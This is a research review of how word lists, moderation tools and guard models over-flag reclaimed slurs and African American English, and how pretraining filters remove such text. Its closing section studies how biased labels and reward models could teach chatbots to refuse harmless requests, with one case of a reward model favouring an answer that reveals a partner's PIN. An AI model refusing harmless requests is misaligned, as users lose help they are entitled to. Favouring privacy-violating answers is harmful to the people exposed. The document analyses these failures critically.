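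One test used 464 sentences that both annotators judged were clearly written by an in-group author. One template includes the words "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" places the writer in the group. No model had an F1 score above 0.24 on these sentences, on a scale from 0 to 1.

That score is hard to interpret because very few of the sentences were harmful. The published recall figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, which implies that only 15 of the 464 sentences were harmful. Flagging sentences at random would therefore give a precision of about 3%. False positive rates are more informative and can be roughly calculated from the published precision and recall, though rounding could shift some of these rates by several points.

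| Model | Sentence only | Told that the author is in-group | Also given worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 35% | 16–22% |
| Llama 2 | 45% | 45% | 15% |
| Mistral 7B | 28% | 11% | 5% |
| Detoxify | 48% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Perspective | 18% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The range for GPT-3.5 is there because its published precision and F1 score don't quite agree.)

The worked examples were four posts, each with its author's identity, a harm score and the reasoning behind the score. They helped all three language models, though Mistral achieved its low rate while catching only 5 of the 15 harmful sentences, down from 11 when given the sentence alone.

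Dorn and colleagues also measured how much the models' scores depended on which slur filled the blank. When the models had no information about the author, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators' labels. The models were reacting partly to the word itself, as a blocklist does, though less so as the prompt gave more context.

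The researchers picked tweets that one classifier had scored as toxic, which makes the test harder than a random sample of reclaimed uses would be. These rates therefore don't show how often the models would flag reclaimed slurs on a real website.

### Twitch's AutoMod

The live-streaming site Twitch allows some otherwise forbidden words "in an empowering way or as terms of endearment when such intent is clear". Its AutoMod tool holds suspicious chat messages until the streamer or a moderator approves them. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues tested whether AutoMod follows this policy.

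Researchers picked 20 sensitive words and phrases from a dataset of social media posts and had GPT-4o use them in harmless sentences meant to teach or empower. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the "Some Filtering" setting and 98.5% at the maximum setting. In one demonstration, it held back the message "All LGBTQ people should live freely".

This is only partly a test of reclaimed slurs. The researchers chose words they did not consider slurs, and one of their published examples is about educating people on the terrorist group ISIS. Another, in which a group of women proudly call themselves "bitches", is much closer to reclamation. Because the researchers hand-picked the words, the figures don't apply to ordinary chat. AutoMod blocked about 9% of harmless posts from the same dataset.

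In a second experiment, the researchers took 110 hateful messages that Twitch's AutoMod had let through and replaced the targeted group's name with a slur for that group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The messages deserved blocking in both versions, so the slurs, rather than the hostility, triggered the blocking.

A keyword blocklist may have caused some of those blocks. Some messages in the audit disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and the researchers inferred that Twitch applies a blocklist first. The N-word was the most common word in the missing messages. Twitch describes AutoMod as machine learning, and no blocklist is known to have been used to label its training data.

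Twitch is not an isolated case. In their audit of five commercial moderation services, Hartmann and colleagues also found wrongful flags on reclaimed slurs.

### When community members disagree

If outsiders misread reclaimed slurs, community members could supply the labels instead. This assumes that members would agree with each other, and Chance and colleagues tested whether they do.

They gathered about 12,000 posts containing the N-word, "bitch" or the f-slur (a slur for gay men) and added texts from existing hate speech datasets. From these they chose 100 texts for each slur, including some that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic and some that it had scored as not toxic. As in QueerReclaimLex, people labelled texts that had been chosen with a word list. The 21 annotators were Black, LGBTQIA+ or women, and each worked on a slur that their community had reclaimed. Six to nine annotators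 read each text.

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The researchers treat 0.80 as high. Averaged over seven questions, alpha was 0.06 for the N-word, 0.15 for the f-slur and 0.21 for "bitch". The next table shows five of the questions.

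| Question | N-word | F-slur | "Bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this pride reclamation, insular reclamation or neither? | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Whom does the slur target? | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Should a system report it if the author is in-group? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Should a system report it if the author is an outsider? | −0.06 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

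The negative alpha for the N-word may be misleading. If nearly everyone wants outsiders reported for using the word, the disagreement expected by chance is very small, so a few dissenting answers can push alpha below zero.

Some disagreements arose because the texts were short. One post said that certain women "want a lemonade moment so bad", which one reader took as a reference to Beyoncé and another found meaningless. Some posts with "bitch" were about dogs, and some with the f-slur used it to mean cigarettes, as is common in Britain. Other disagreements were about the words themselves. In an interview, one trans participant declined to reclaim the f-slur because it seemed to belong to gay men who are not trans.

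Chance and colleagues argue that such disagreement is a real feature of how communities interpret these words, not noise. The interviews support this, but the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from differing values and how much from missing context. The researchers also deliberately gave the annotators no training. Dorn and colleagues gave their annotators a written definition of harm, and pairs agreed on 83% of the sentences with an in-group author. But that definition had already settled much of the question. Stricter instructions can increase agreement, but the labels then partly reflect the researcher's view.

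Disagreement within a community is a problem for any dataset that stores one correct label per text. Suppose 60% of a community would call a certain post reclaimed and 40% would call it derogatory. If a developer asks five randomly chosen members and takes the majority answer, the label will be "derogatory" about 32% of the time. Another panel could easily reverse the label without anyone in either panel making a mistake.

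A dataset could store the 60% instead. The website would still have to remove the post or leave it up, but it could decide openly how many members must object before it removes a post. It might also choose different thresholds for different communities.

If Perspective's identity-attack score is taken as an estimate of the chance that a person would report a post, it suited outsiders' use of the N-word far better than Black users' own. For posts containing the word, the score differed by an average of 0.14 from the share of annotators who would report the post if its author were an outsider, compared with 0.42 if the author were Black.

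### Writing the policy into the prompt

Some newer moderation systems take a written policy as input along with each text. In principle, a company could reduce over-blocking by adding a sentence to the policy saying that reclaimed slurs are allowed, without collecting new labels or retraining anything.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested this on the same 300 posts. They compared four moderation systems (OpenAI's omni-moderation, Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and AllenAI's WildGuard) with four general-purpose language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildLlama), and included Perspective as a ninth system for comparison. None of the nine is known to have been trained on labels produced by a blocklist, although ShieldGemma's policy explicitly forbids racial slurs.

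The researchers took the annotators' majority vote as the right answer, which made about 59% of the posts reclaimed and the rest derogatory. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Across all three slurs, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for "bitch" and lowest for the N-word, where Llama 3.1 did best with 0.04 and nearly every other system scored below zero. Labeling every post as reclaimed would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and omni-moderation did better than that, and only with extra instructions.

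WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and nearly every derogatory one, so on this data it behaved almost like a blocklist of three slurs. But its developers built it mainly to check conversations with chatbots, whereas the researchers gave it social media posts and counted its label "harmful request" as "derogatory". They likewise counted Llama Guard 3's label "unsafe" as "derogatory". A system can call a post unsafe for reasons unrelated to whether the slur is reclaimed, so the results are better evidence of how these systems perform on social media than of how they perform the jobs they were built for.

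Two features of the test also make low agreement likely. The annotators judged reclamation on the assumption that the author was in-group, but the basic prompt told the models nothing about the author. A model that assumed an outsider had written the N-word would often have been marked wrong for a reasonable guess. The annotators also barely agreed among themselves. Their alpha on whether a use was reclaimed was −0.025 for the N-word, 0.096 for the f-slur and 0.211 for "bitch". The systems' results followed the same order. Chance and Chang suggest that the systems understand Black users' language least well. That may be true, but unreliable majority votes could produce the same pattern.

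#### What the definitions changed

A longer prompt defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community. It improved the F1 scores of GPT-4o, omni-moderation and Gemma 2 but lowered those of Llama 3.1 and WildLlama. When those two models changed their answers, the new answers were more often wrong than right. The experiment can't show whether the definitions or the information about the author helped, because the prompt added both at once. In this test, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 had no prompt that could be changed this way.

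The models' written explanations changed more consistently than their verdicts. With the longer prompt, explanations for both labels repeated the wording of the definitions. "Reclamatory", a word from that prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the N-word was *derogatory*. The models also had to sort each slur's use into one of eight categories, such as quotation or sarcasm. The longer prompt raised Gemma 2's accuracy on this task from 25% to 41% but cut WildLlama's from 28% to 5%, worse than random guessing.

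Researchers added a statement to ShieldGemma's policy that reclaimed language is not a violation, and the model's F1 score for recognising reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. Most of the gain came from flagging fewer posts overall rather than from better judgement.

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a post breaks the policy, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a flag. The added statement lowered this probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. A reclaimed post that had scored 0.60 might now score 0.47 and no longer be flagged, but a derogatory post that had scored 0.55 might also fall below the threshold. For the N-word, the average drops were almost equal, at 0.15 for reclaimed posts and 0.13 for derogatory ones, so the statement did very little to separate the two uses.

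Flagging less improves the score here because most of the posts used slurs in a reclaimed way. A program that never flagged anything would count every reclaimed post correctly, with a precision of 59% and an F1 score of 0.74, which is higher than ShieldGemma's improved score. A company might reasonably accept more missed insults in return for fewer wrongful flags, but it could get much the same result by raising the threshold.

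The figures for each slur are rough because the study covers only 300 English posts and three slurs. The general-purpose models are also much weaker than the best current ones, so their mixed response to definitions is weak evidence of how a new model would respond.

### When the author is unknown

The hardest case is a post that could be either friendly or hostile, from an account that says nothing about its owner. Guessing from the text alone means relying on how common each kind of author is. Let q be the share of such posts that come from in-group authors. With the labels from Dorn and colleagues, the chance that a post is harmful is

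0.155 × q + 0.824 × (1 − q).

This equals 50% when q is about 48%. Above that, leaving the posts up is right more often than removing them. The exact figure depends on the researchers' sentences and definition, and using it as a cutoff means counting a wrongful removal as no worse than a missed attack. Still, the calculation shows why the same rule can work well in a forum for queer users and badly on a site where most people who use the word are outsiders. A system can take the forum into account without knowing anything about the person posting.

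A moderation filter could use the rest of the conversation to judge how a slur is meant. If the other person replies with the same word and a joke, the exchange is probably friendly. AutoMod doesn't appear to use this context. When Shukla and colleagues mixed 100 hateful messages with 100 harmless ones, it blocked the same 35 hateful messages as it had before the harmless ones were added.

The next step is to look at the author's profile. MultiPRIDE, a research competition on reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs in English, Italian and Spanish, invited participants to infer from profiles whether users belonged to the LGBTQ+ community. One team, AIWizards, built a system that combines numerical representations of the author's bio and the tweet. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams submitted 61 sets of results for the text-only task and 27 for the task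 with bios.

A bio can help when someone states their identity in it, but it helps people with reason to hide their identity the least. A gay user who isn't out would remain "unknown" and face more wrongful flags than one who is out. A hostile user could also lie. To cover people who state nothing, a company would have to guess their identity from their contacts, location or writing. Those guesses would often be wrong, since dialect was only weakly related to race in the survey that Sap and colleagues used. When the guesses were right, the company would hold a record of people's race or sexuality without their consent, and a leak or a government demand could expose them.

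Chance and colleagues oppose predicting authors' identities for this reason, warning that it supports surveillance. Chance and Chang's earlier *Re-imagining Virtual Communities* (2025) similarly advises researchers not to infer a user's demographics from emoji, location or dialect unless the user has stated them.

Even a correct guess about whether a speaker belongs to the group might not show whether they mean a slur as an insult. *Who Reclaims Slurs?* (Cepollaro and López de Sa, 2022) argues that outsiders sometimes reclaim slurs successfully too, and members of a group can use its slur to insult each other. People also disagree about who counts as a member. In Chance and Chang's earlier survey of 12 Black social media users, 11 thought that in-group members should be free to use the N-word and 10 thought that outsiders never should. But they disagreed about whether the in-group was African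 Americans or the whole African diaspora.

Many users avoid the filters by writing the N-word with an asterisk. When the same study made this change in tweets that had spelled the word out, Detoxify's identity-attack score fell by 30.7% on average. Attackers can also use altered spellings to avoid detection. Shukla and colleagues found that some disguised spellings of sensitive words cut AutoMod's detection rate from 100% to 4%.

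Chance and Chang recommend sending posts whose meaning depends on the speaker to human reviewers and giving the affected communities a say in the policy. A reviewer who sees only the post has the same problem as the software, but one who can read the whole conversation or ask the author may be able to work out what the post means without the company storing a guess about anyone's race or sexuality.

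## Text removed by word lists before training, and its overlap with guard models

A language model learns how people use a word from the texts that contain it. A pretraining filter that deletes every document containing "dyke" removes the insults, along with the memoirs, film reviews and forum posts in which lesbians use the word about themselves. Such filters delete whole documents, so they can remove a long guide to pregnancy because of one sentence about sex.

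Long documents run the greatest risk. Suppose each word in a document has a small, independent chance p of being on the list. A document of n words then survives with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a filter that removes any document containing a listed word keeps 96% of 400-word pages but only 61% of 5,000-word reports.

C4 is the web text used to train Google's T5 model. Its developers removed every page that contained a word from a list Shutterstock had written for search suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues compared versions of C4 with and without this step in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The step removed 30 million of 395 million documents, or 8%, but 21% of the text, because the removed documents were on average more than three times as long as the rest.

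The filtering also affected T5's vocabulary, the set of word pieces the model processes. The developers built the English part of it from the filtered text, so "sex" has no piece of its own and T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

### What the list took out of C4

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Some of the others consisted of hate speech, but others covered medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

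To see which identity terms the list affected most, the researchers calculated an association score called pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ share of documents that mention the term and were removed ÷ (share that mention it × share removed) ].

A PMI score of zero means that documents with the term are no more likely to be removed than others. Terms for sexual orientation, such as "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest scores, above those for race and ethnicity. However, PMI doesn't measure how much of the text about gay people was removed.

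Much of the removed text was probably pornography. When the researchers read a sample of 50 removed documents, they found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or dating. Most of these documents were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but it also removed a lot of harmless text about gay people.

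The differences between dialects were larger. Dodge and colleagues used the neighbourhood-based dialect model described earlier to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The list removed 42% of the AAE documents and 32% of the Hispanic-aligned ones, compared with 6.2% of the white-aligned ones. In the finished corpus, 97.8% of documents were white-aligned and 0.07% were AAE.

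The 42% figure is hard to interpret because the dialect model was trained on tweets and works badly on web pages. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues had three AAE speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts that the model had selected from C4. The readers found features of AAE in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a 50% to 60% probability of being AAE, but in only 23% of those to which it gave a probability above 90%. Many of these pages were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The list therefore removed 42% of the documents that the model classified as AAE, and probably fewer than half of those were actually AAE.

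Better evidence that the list removed real AAE comes from grammar. Deas and colleagues used a separate classifier to look for 17 grammatical features in C4 with and without the list applied. All 17 were rarer in the filtered version. Dropping "is", as in "he running", was the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. A word list can't detect a missing verb, so it must have removed these sentences because of other words in the same documents.

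### AAE in other corpora

AAE was rare in C4 even without the blocklist. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents labelled AAE in the version without the list and 280,604 in the version with it, a 37% drop. The list cut AAE's share of all documents from about 0.11% to 0.08%.

The shortage could come from the websites in the crawl or from C4's other cleaning rules. One of those rules dropped any page that a language detector gave less than a 99% probability of being English.

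Documents labelled AAE made up a tiny share of each of 12 English training corpora. The share was 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, 0.007% in the first RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages. RefinedWeb, whose developers did not apply a word list to page text, had 0.12%, about the same as C4 without its word list.

Newer filters tend to be models rather than word lists. Deas and colleagues tested 16 of them, including language detectors, toxicity classifiers and page-quality models. None is known to have been trained on labels from a word list. On pages from RedPajama-v2, 13 of the 16 gave lower scores to African American English (AAE) than to white-aligned English, which makes AAE pages more likely to be removed.

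This comparison has the same weakness as the 42% figure. The researchers chose pages with an AAE estimate of at least 80%, but their readers had found AAE features in fewer than a third of such pages in C4. Some filters may have been correctly rejecting lists of search terms. A fairer test would use pages that AAE speakers had checked.

Restoring the deleted pages would also bring back some bad text. The readers judged that pages from the unfiltered version were more often inappropriate for a language model to generate and more often reinforced stereotypes. But they also called 29% of the AAE texts that survived the list inappropriate and 25% stereotyping. Such text often survived because the writer had disguised a swear word with asterisks or a different spelling. The percentages are rough because the readers barely agreed with one another on these two questions. The readers also thought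 about half of the surviving texts with AAE features were unlikely to be by AAE speakers. Some came from companies imitating the dialect in their marketing.

### Whose names disappear

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied mentions of people instead of dialects. They drew five samples from Common Crawl, each with about 128,000 mentions of known people, and applied seven filters to the sentences or documents containing those names. They grouped the people by gender and origin, using a "post-colonial" category that also covers some minorities in Western countries, including African Americans.

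| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Short Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
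| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The Shutterstock list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men, partly because of the kind of page the women appeared on. Among Western women, the lists and toxicity classifiers most often removed mentions of pornographic actors, an occupation that was not among the five most common in the full sample.

The Shutterstock list had little effect on the whole sample, lowering women's share of all mentions from 21.5% to 21.2%, according to the table. The filter that kept only text resembling OpenWebText, a collection of pages recommended by Reddit users, raised women's share to 24.7%. But C4's developers deleted whole documents, so the list's effect there may have been larger than these sentence counts indicate.

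### What this does to a model

The prediction that the list makes models worse at AAE is reasonable, but it is based on related experiments. Neither Dodge and colleagues nor Deas and colleagues trained one model on text filtered with the list and another on text without that filtering to compare how well they understand AAE.

The closest is by Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*. They took GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and made it less toxic in four ways:

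- training it further on non-toxic comments only
- using a toxicity classifier to adjust its internal state as it wrote (PPLM)
- combining its predictions with those of a smaller model trained to avoid toxic text (GeDi)
- generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic

All four relied on human-labelled comments from Civil Comments. No word list is known to have set those labels, although the researchers used a list of identity terms to find some of their test tweets.

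They measured the damage with perplexity, which is

exp(−average log-probability that the model gives to each next word).

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups.

For AAE, the researchers used tweets with the same meaning in both dialects, so differences in content don't explain the result. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. As they made GeDi stronger, the ratio rose, reaching nearly 400 at an extreme setting. The gap widened as they strengthened each method that changed the model's predictions.

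Crowdworkers found the same problem when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from the original GPT-2. All the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in AAE.

Xu and colleagues blame the labels, which associate AAE and identity terms with toxicity. A model that learns to avoid toxic text then learns to avoid AAE and identity terms too. The first method is the most similar to a pretraining filter because it also controls which texts the model is trained on. But it adds a final round of training to a model already trained on unfiltered text, so the effect of a pretraining filter may differ in size.

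### The case for filtering

Filtering training data with word lists reduces toxic output. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021), Ngo, Raterink and colleagues trained models at the AI company Cohere on differently filtered versions of the same web text. They used the CMU list after removing identity terms such as "asian" and "canadian".

They tried a second filter in addition to the list. They wrote hateful or inflammatory sentences, such as one calling Black people inferior, and had a language model calculate how likely each sentence was to follow each document. If a sentence was too likely, they removed the document.

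| Training text | Maximum toxicity of output | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.93 | 68.0% |
| Word list | 0.88 | 62.2% |
| Word list and second filter | 0.78 | 67.5% |

The word list produced only a third of the total reduction in toxicity. It also seemed to lower accuracy by nearly six points on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. But removing even more text with the second filter restored most of that accuracy, so some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs.

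In another comparison with smaller models, the list lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 46.2%. The gap stayed almost the same after the researchers removed test passages that contained listed words, so the loss affected text without any listed words.

Two features of the experiment make the benefit hard to measure. The "unfiltered" text included C4, much of which had presumably already been filtered with the Shutterstock list. The toxicity scores also came from Perspective, which often overrates the toxicity of harmless identity terms and AAE. A model that stopped mentioning gay people would therefore score as less toxic even if it were no less hateful.

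Filtering by classifier also has drawbacks. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers trained models on C4 after removing text above a given toxicity score. Lowering the limit from 0.2 to 0.05 raised the average prediction error from 3.16 to 3.52 on the most toxic web text, and from 2.33 to 2.47 on the least toxic. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that toxicity filtering made models less likely to produce toxic text but also worse at recognising it, which is a disadvantage for anyone who wants to build a guard model on top. This finding concerns toxicity filtering in general, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a word list.

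*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) argues for keeping toxic text. Its researchers added increasing amounts of text from the message board 4chan to the pretraining data. Models trained on more of this text were more toxic at first, but ended up less toxic than the others after the researchers steered them all away from toxicity, apparently because they had a clearer internal representation of what to avoid. This is a good argument against relying on a word list if the developer plans to detoxify the model later, but a much weaker one if the developer will release the pretrained model as it is.

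### Which developers document a word list

There is little evidence that current developers still apply word lists to pretraining text. Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey lists three model families under rule-based filtering, but only T5's documentation clearly describes applying a word list to the text of pages. Gemma's report mentions "heuristics" without specifying them.

Falcon's developers decided against filtering page text with a word list. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains that C4's list had removed too much legal and medical text, and that classifiers risked removing too much text from minorities. The developers instead blocked 4.6 million web domains and matched a list of words against page addresses. This keeps a medical page with the word "sex" in its text, but may remove one with a listed word in its address. *Toxicity of the Commons* notes that filtering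 by address can reduce pornography but does not directly deal with other toxic text.

Some developers still used lists after that, as with the Dutch model Fietje in 2024. Others may have trained on text already filtered with a list, as Cohere's researchers did when they included C4. The newest reports in the survey date from late 2024, so it doesn't show what the developers of today's leading models do.

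### Guard models and the Shutterstock list

A word list could matter twice if guard models flag the same text it removes. Stranisci and colleagues tested for this overlap in their 2026 audit. From 102,727 Common Crawl documents, they took sentences that mentioned a gender or a place of origin, either directly or by naming a known person. They ran four pretraining filters on these sentences: the Shutterstock list, the short Hatebase list, a toxicity classifier from the Dolma corpus, and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. They then ran the guard models Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard.

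Agreement between the Shutterstock list and the guard models, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.25 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with any guard model.

This overlap doesn't show that the guard models learned from the list. The Shutterstock list consists largely of sexual vocabulary, and sexual content is one of Qwen3Guard's categories of harm, so the two would often agree even if neither had influenced the other. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed more closely with each other (0.60) than either did with the list.

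A model is also unlikely to inherit this kind of bias through pretraining. It learns that a word like "porn" is unsafe from the labels in its later training, not from the deletion of every page that contains the word. No word list is known to have produced those labels for any of the three models. A model that had seen few harmless uses of a word might still generalise more crudely from the labels and over-block, but a kappa score can't show whether that happened.

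The guard models also flagged content that no word list in the audit was designed to catch. Of 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guard model marked between 1.5% and 4.2% as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags on these sentences concerned privacy or intellectual property.

### Higher flag rates for transgender people and women

The next table shows how often each system flagged sentences that mentioned different groups.

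| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women | Central American |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% | 99.3% |
| Short Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% | 65.9% |
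| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% | 98.7% |

The Shutterstock list and all three guard models flagged transgender mentions about 1.5 times as often as cisgender ones. The Hatebase list did not, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of vocabulary about transgender people.

Qwen3Guard's figures depend partly on the researchers' decision to count its "controversial" verdict as unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) calls this strict mode and also describes a loose mode, which counts controversial text as safe and would give lower rates.

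A bigger problem is that the researchers describe these rates as coming from sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. This selection can create a difference between groups where none exists. Suppose two groups each appear in 10,000 sentences, and the Shutterstock list flags 200 sentences about each group. A slur list flags another 200 sentences about group A but only 50 about group B, because it contains few slurs for group B. The selected set then has 400 sentences about group A and 250 about group B. Within that set, the Shutterstock list appears to flag 50% of sentences about group A and 80% of those about group B, although it flagged both groups at the same rate in the full data. The slur list's lower rate for transgender mentions could arise in the same way.

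Selection could also raise the guard models' rates, since they tend to agree with the Shutterstock list, but it probably doesn't explain the whole difference. For transgender mentions, the list's rate was 28 percentage points higher and Qwen3Guard's was 25 points higher. Selection alone could produce that 25-point increase only if Qwen3Guard flagged sentences containing a Shutterstock word 87 points more often than other sentences, and its agreement with the list (kappa 0.50) is too low for that.

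The researchers may not have selected the sentences as they describe. If every sentence had at least one flag, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100% for each group, but they add up to only 77% for cisgender mentions. Either way, the rates don't represent ordinary web text. The Shutterstock list flagged about half of these sentences, compared with 2% to 4% of mentions in the 2025 study.

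The Shutterstock list flagged 67% of mentions of non-binary people, well above its rate for men. In the detailed results, however, Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge flagged mentions of non-binary people slightly less often than mentions of men, although the accompanying text describes an increase.

#### The Central American figures

The strangest result is that Llama Guard 3 flagged 96% of Central American mentions, compared with 26% for other regions. The United Nations scheme the researchers used counts Mexico as part of Central America. It is hard to believe that a guard model would flag ordinary sentences about Mexicans or Guatemalans at that rate when it flags only 6.5% of those about Western Europeans.

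Stranisci and colleagues don't explain the figure or give the number of sentences. There must have been at least 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of them and a single sentence would be a larger share of any smaller group. The figure therefore isn't based on just a handful of sentences, but hundreds of them could come from a few pornographic websites that repeat the same text, or from pages about one performer born in the region. The statistical test would miss this if it treated every sentence as independent. Counting the documents and names behind the sentences would show whether this happened. Until someone does that, the result is poor evidence of bias against Central Americans in general.

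#### What two readers would have kept

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training corpus. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. One sentence they would have kept describes a film's "blonde baby dyke" and its African-American drag queen as the most compelling characters.

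The students agreed on 85% of sentences (kappa 0.46). Their reasons for keeping text included practical information, political viewpoints and first-person testimony. The Dolma classifier, for instance, had flagged a description of how doctors examine warts. Advertisements for sex work were harder to judge. The students argued for removing some because the advertisements treated women as commodities, and for keeping others because removal would make sex workers invisible.

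These percentages probably exaggerate the error rate for flagged text in general, because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the filters and guard models disagreed. The students also answered a question about training data, while guard models screen what a chatbot reads and writes. Someone could reasonably keep an advertisement for cannabis sweets in a training corpus but not want a chatbot to write one.

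## From biased labels to refusals

A blocklist could make a chatbot refuse harmless requests even if the chatbot never uses the list. For that to happen, three things must all be true:

1. The list affects which texts get a harmful label, either directly or through a classifier trained on its labels.
2. Developers use those labels to decide which requests get a refusal in the training data, or to score the answers that training rewards.
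3. The chatbot learns to refuse because of the words in a request, not because of what the request asks for.

The classifier experiments described earlier support the first premise well, and small experiments with chatbots support the third. The second premise depends on how companies build their training data, which they seldom disclose. None of the studies below traces the effects of a documented word list through to refusals, so they make the whole chain plausible but don't test it.

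If the 904 group B posts that the list marked in the two-group example had been requests to a chatbot, and the developer had paired each one with a refusal, 87% of those refusals would have taught the model to decline something harmless. But people or a capable language model might check the marked requests before anyone writes the refusals, and later training on helpful answers might undo some of the harm.

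### How labels become refusal examples

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020) clearly describes how labels become refusals. The researchers ran a safety classifier over a chatbot's training conversations. Whenever it flagged a message or the reply to it, they replaced the reply with a canned response or a change of subject, such as an offer to talk about paddleboarding. They then trained the chatbot on the altered conversations, so every false positive became an example of dodging a harmless message.

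No word list is known to have set that classifier's labels. The researchers do discuss a list of unsafe words, but for blocking those words while the chatbot writes. They also built a second classifier, for sensitive topics, using Reddit messages that no person had judged. They labelled each message by the forum it came from, so everything in a religion forum counted as "religion". A message flagged for religion, politics, drugs, medical advice or sex could then trigger a canned reply. The researchers knew these labels were noisy, and collected 1,811 examples from conversations between paid workers to check the classifier. This process is close to the chain above, but it uses a list of forums instead of words, and the classifier triggers the canned reply at run time instead of changing the chatbot's training.

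*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) warns that chatbots trained on canned replies can overuse them. As a remedy, the researchers paired harmless conversations with the canned reply and used these pairs as examples of what the chatbot should not write.

### How labels become reward scores

When developers train a chatbot on people's preferences between answers, they often use a reward model, which learns from those preferences to score new answers. The chatbot then trains to earn high scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. A common form of this training maximises

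average reward − β × (distance from the original model),

where β sets how strongly training discourages change, and the distance is a standard measure called KL divergence. Suppose the chatbot can give either one refusal or one helpful answer. At the optimum,

odds of refusing = original odds × exp[(reward for refusing − reward for helping) / β].

If a biased reward model adds δ to the score of refusals whenever a request contains a certain word, the optimal policy's odds of refusing that request are exp(δ/β) times what they would otherwise be. With δ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, which raises a 2% chance of refusal to 13%. Real training only approximates this optimum, but the formula shows how a small bias in scores can greatly increase refusals.

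In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models for a related bias, against AAE. No known word list shaped the models' training data. The researchers took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, and used fixed rules for grammar and spelling to turn all the text into AAE. Every model then picked the better answer less often, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them.

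Lower accuracy doesn't necessarily mean more refusals. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In standard English, a reward model correctly scored the refusal higher, but in AAE it gave the higher score to the answer that provided a PIN.

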